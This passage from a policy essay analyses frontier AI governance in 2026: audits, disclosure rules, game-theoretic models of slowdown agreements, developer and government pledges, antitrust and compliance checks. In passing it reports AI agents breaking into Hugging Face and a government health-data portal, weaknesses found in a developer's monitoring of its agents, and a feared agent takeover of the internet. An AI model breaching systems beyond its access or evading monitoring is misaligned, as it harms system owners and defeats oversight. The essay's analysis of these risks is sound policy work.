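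No one has measured how many such mistakes auditors catch. The best evidence that outsiders can find important faults comes from METR and Redwood Research, which discovered weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission avoid this problem by appointing independent experts and requesting access to the model, including its source code. In the United States, Illinois has adopted disclosure rules like those in other states and added an audit requirement.

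The EU first used its powers in late August, when it issued formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, one group of questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal problems that a company would not report itself. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, so there is still little evidence of how strictly the Commission will enforce it.

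Disclosure can backfire in a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know how close their rivals are may spend less on safety. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking developers to report mainly incidents, safeguards and pauses, and by keeping details of unreleased capabilities confidential. Developers would then learn when a competitor has slowed down without learning exactly how far ahead it is.

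Opponents also argue that rules delay the benefits of AI. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than 90% of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of testing a few frontier models.

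For a single model, the cost of delay is easier to estimate. In the worked example, release brought the developer and users $3 billion in combined benefits. If these arrived evenly over a year, a two-week test would delay about $115 million of them. The test would be worth that delay if it reduced the $5 billion of expected harm by more than 2.3%. A model that could save many lives would justify less waiting, and one with little expected harm might not need the test.

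In America, the dispute is now about whether federal law should replace state rules. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order and later moves by the White House and the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would use a statute to stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

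Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Those provisions would cover some of developers' work with unreleased models, where customers have no influence. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, but the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

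## Agreements among developers and states to slow down

A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. If all developers slow down, each roughly keeps its place and they all gain time for safety work. But an agreement to do this requires each developer to believe that the others are slowing down, and even then a developer may cheat if it could gain enough by doing so.

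### When a promise is enough

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows one developer's payoff, in made-up units that include its profits and its share of the harm from any disaster.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If a developer gets 4 for racing and 3 for slowing down when its rival slows down, and 1 for racing and 0 for slowing down when its rival races, then racing is best whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI companies' position as this problem, the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not help, because each developer would do better by breaking it. An expected penalty of more than 1 for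 racing would make slowing down best whatever the rival does. If inspectors caught only a quarter of cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 4, which is the entire payoff from racing against a slow rival.

Racing against a rival that slows might be worth only 2, for instance because the winner would also suffer from a disaster it caused. Each developer then wants to do whatever the other does. If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so slowing is better when p is above 50%. An agreement can then last without penalties if each developer sees enough of what the other is doing to stay confident that it will slow.

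Even in this more favourable case, a developer's public promise to slow down is weak evidence that it will. A developer that plans to race gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if its rival slows, so it too has a reason to promise restraint.

Real developers choose again every few months and can return to racing if a rival cheats. Suppose cheating yields a payoff of 4 per period until the other developer discovers it, after which both race permanently. If the contest has a probability d of continuing after each period, and discovery takes k periods, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when d^k is at least one third. With d at 50%, the agreement survives if discovery takes one period but not if it takes two. Fast detection can therefore partly replace a penalty, unless one period of cheating is enough to win the race.

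*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) named five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. Four of them correspond to payoffs in the table. The examples below start from the version in which racing against a slow rival has a payoff of 2, and change one number at a time.

| Condition | Example | Confidence needed before slowing is best |
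|---|---|---|
| High trust: each expects the other to cooperate | Payoffs unchanged | 50%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside: slowing together is worth more | 3 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure: slowing alone costs less | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage: racing against a slow rival pays less | 2 becomes 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside: racing together is worse | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

Some of these conditions depend on beliefs that people can correct. Askell and her co-authors suggested telling developers and the public when they underestimate safety risks or overestimate how much developers' interests conflict. They expected misunderstandings to be especially damaging between countries with different languages and cultures.

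Agreement gets harder as the number of developers grows. With five developers, slowing down might be worthwhile for one only if the other four slow down too. If it needs to be 50% confident that all four will do so, it must be about 84% confident in each, assuming that they decide independently.

### What developers and governments have promised

Since 2024, companies, their employees and two governments have taken several public steps towards coordination. Only the Seoul commitments include a promise to stop, and that promise is conditional.

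| Initiative | Who made it | What they promised | How anyone can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 AI companies at first | Not to develop or release a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they set | The companies' published safety frameworks | Criticism |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | Nothing: they asked for government help | Not applicable | Not applicable |
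| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Anthropic, with OpenAI joining the first step | To give outside evaluators access like an employee's | The evaluators' reports | No stated penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Internal controls, audits and board reviews | Auditors that the companies hire | No formal penalty |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments | To hold talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents | Whether the talks and reports happen | No stated penalty |

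An unusually wide group of companies signed the agreement at the Seoul summit, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could loosen its promise by rewriting its safety framework, without openly breaking the agreement. According to Axios, four of the leading companies have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which the experts behind the July 2026 safety grades called "moving the goalposts".

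The employees' letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they wanted the American government to help build the means to slow AI development in case this became necessary.

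OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". The letter probably did more to build trust between companies than to restrain them, because it showed each one that senior people at its rivals were willing to consider slowing down.

### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

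Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should start slowing the growth of their models' capabilities now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, he wrote, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

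He proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, much as supervisors do in some banks. They would check training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators.

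Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

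Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not address Amodei's first reason for slowing down, because the company could still use the model to build the next one.

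By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei had published a second essay asking for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wanted binding rules because one company that refused to cooperate could endanger everyone. He proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. That is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic had adopted for itself, which suggests that the company would accept more restraint if its rivals had to do the same.

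The evaluators' independence is in dispute. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract of that size gives Accenture a reason not to offend Anthropic. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would probably learn more from an evaluator that the rival had helped choose.

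### The White House accord

Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he signed a one-page agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. The signatories include the five developers with the most computing power. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), each company agreed to set up internal controls on models during training and use, a team that checks those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and makes the company fix problems.

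The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would face no formal penalty. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to comply might face an investigation for deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was already examining whether several AI companies had behaved unfairly or deceptively.

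The companies accepted their first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will create the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the Seoul commitments, since outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor. If the audits work, they could be the basis for a later agreement on pace, because each company would already have auditors who know what it is training.

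### Talks between the United States and China

In late September the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Days later the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both governments promised a further exchange by the end of November.

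The channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for health data.

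Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, including by sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The written statements did not mention this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi said more generally that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

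Neither the September announcement nor Bessent's account of the November meeting mentions a limit on how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could still make a later agreement more likely, because each government would learn something about whether the other reports bad news honestly. They learn much less from a spoken understanding about military decisions, because neither can easily see how the other's armed forces use AI.

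### Antitrust law

Competition law makes it risky for American developers to agree with each other to slow down. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hard on competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

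Companies may generally lobby together for a law, and each may slow down by itself in the hope that others will follow, as in the pauses of 2026. But they can't safely promise each other to delay their models, which is the promise they would need in the situation shown in the two-player table. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

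An exemption from antitrust law would let AI companies agree to slow down, but it could also let them coordinate on prices or keep out newcomers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. The FTC's chairman has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that protect them from competition. A government could avoid much of the problem by setting the pace itself, since companies that obey a legal limit don't need a private agreement with their rivals.

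### Checking whether a developer has slowed down

It is difficult to hide the hardware for a large training run, but not difficult to hide what the hardware is being used for. About 8% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete a run of Grok 4's size in 100 days, so the run could take place among chips that serve customers. Someone who could see only the building and its power supply would probably miss the run, while an evaluator with access to the company's job schedules and code would have a much better chance of detecting it.

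A limit on training compute would also fail to restrict better training methods. If compute stopped growing fivefold a year but better methods still tripled its effect each year, progress would continue at about 40% of its previous rate (ln 3 ÷ ln 15). The rate would probably be somewhat lower, because finding better methods also takes computing power. Amodei prefers limits based on capability, with a regulator blocking models above certain thresholds unless safety had also improved. He has not suggested values for the thresholds, and developers could dispute every test result.

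AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary pause that covers internal models as well as released ones. For example, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to run models instead of training them. Inspectors would then only need to check whether a company was doing any training, and customers' bills would give them some independent evidence. The rule would have to allow only work for outside customers, because a company can also run a model to produce training data or do research for its next one. It would also stop safety experiments unless the government exempted them, and companies could misuse the exemption.

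Checking another country's compliance is harder still, because a government is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read its leading developers' code. In his plan, Amodei relies on embedded evaluators at home and says that coordination with authoritarian governments must take seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

### The case against slowing down

A joint slowdown delays benefits more than a pause by one company does. When Anthropic holds back a model, its customers can buy OpenAI's, but if all the leading developers hold back, nobody gets a better model. Patients who would have benefited from faster medical research are among those harmed by the delay. The delay is worthwhile only if developers use the time to reduce a large enough risk.

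Developers outside the agreement could also gain on those inside it. If the American leaders halved their pace for a year while Chinese developers kept theirs, the leaders would lose six months of progress. Their present lead of roughly four to ten months would become somewhere between a two-month deficit and a four-month lead. Followers would probably slow somewhat too, because they learn partly from the leaders' models. Even so, the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the present lead, so he wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China.

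The two goals conflict to some extent. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. American officials also present their lead as a form of safety. Bessent said it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the two-player table, both governments seem to believe that racing against a slow rival is worth 4. If they are right, more dialogue won't be enough, and no authority can penalise either of them.

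Other critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Under a ban, regulators would not have to decide what pace is safe, but they would still need to define the banned systems and detect anyone building them.

Incumbents also have a selfish reason to ask for restraint. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares safety rules written by a leading developer to approval rules for generic drugs written by the companies that sell the originals. The cost of compliance could be an obstacle for smaller companies. Anthropic's reported contract with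 Accenture costs $200 million a year, which is little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue but would be 40% of the total for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

However, Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies, so most start-ups would not have to pay for such evaluators. A slower frontier would also give followers time to catch up, which a leader protecting its position should not want. Anthropic would benefit more from limits on how followers catch up. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.
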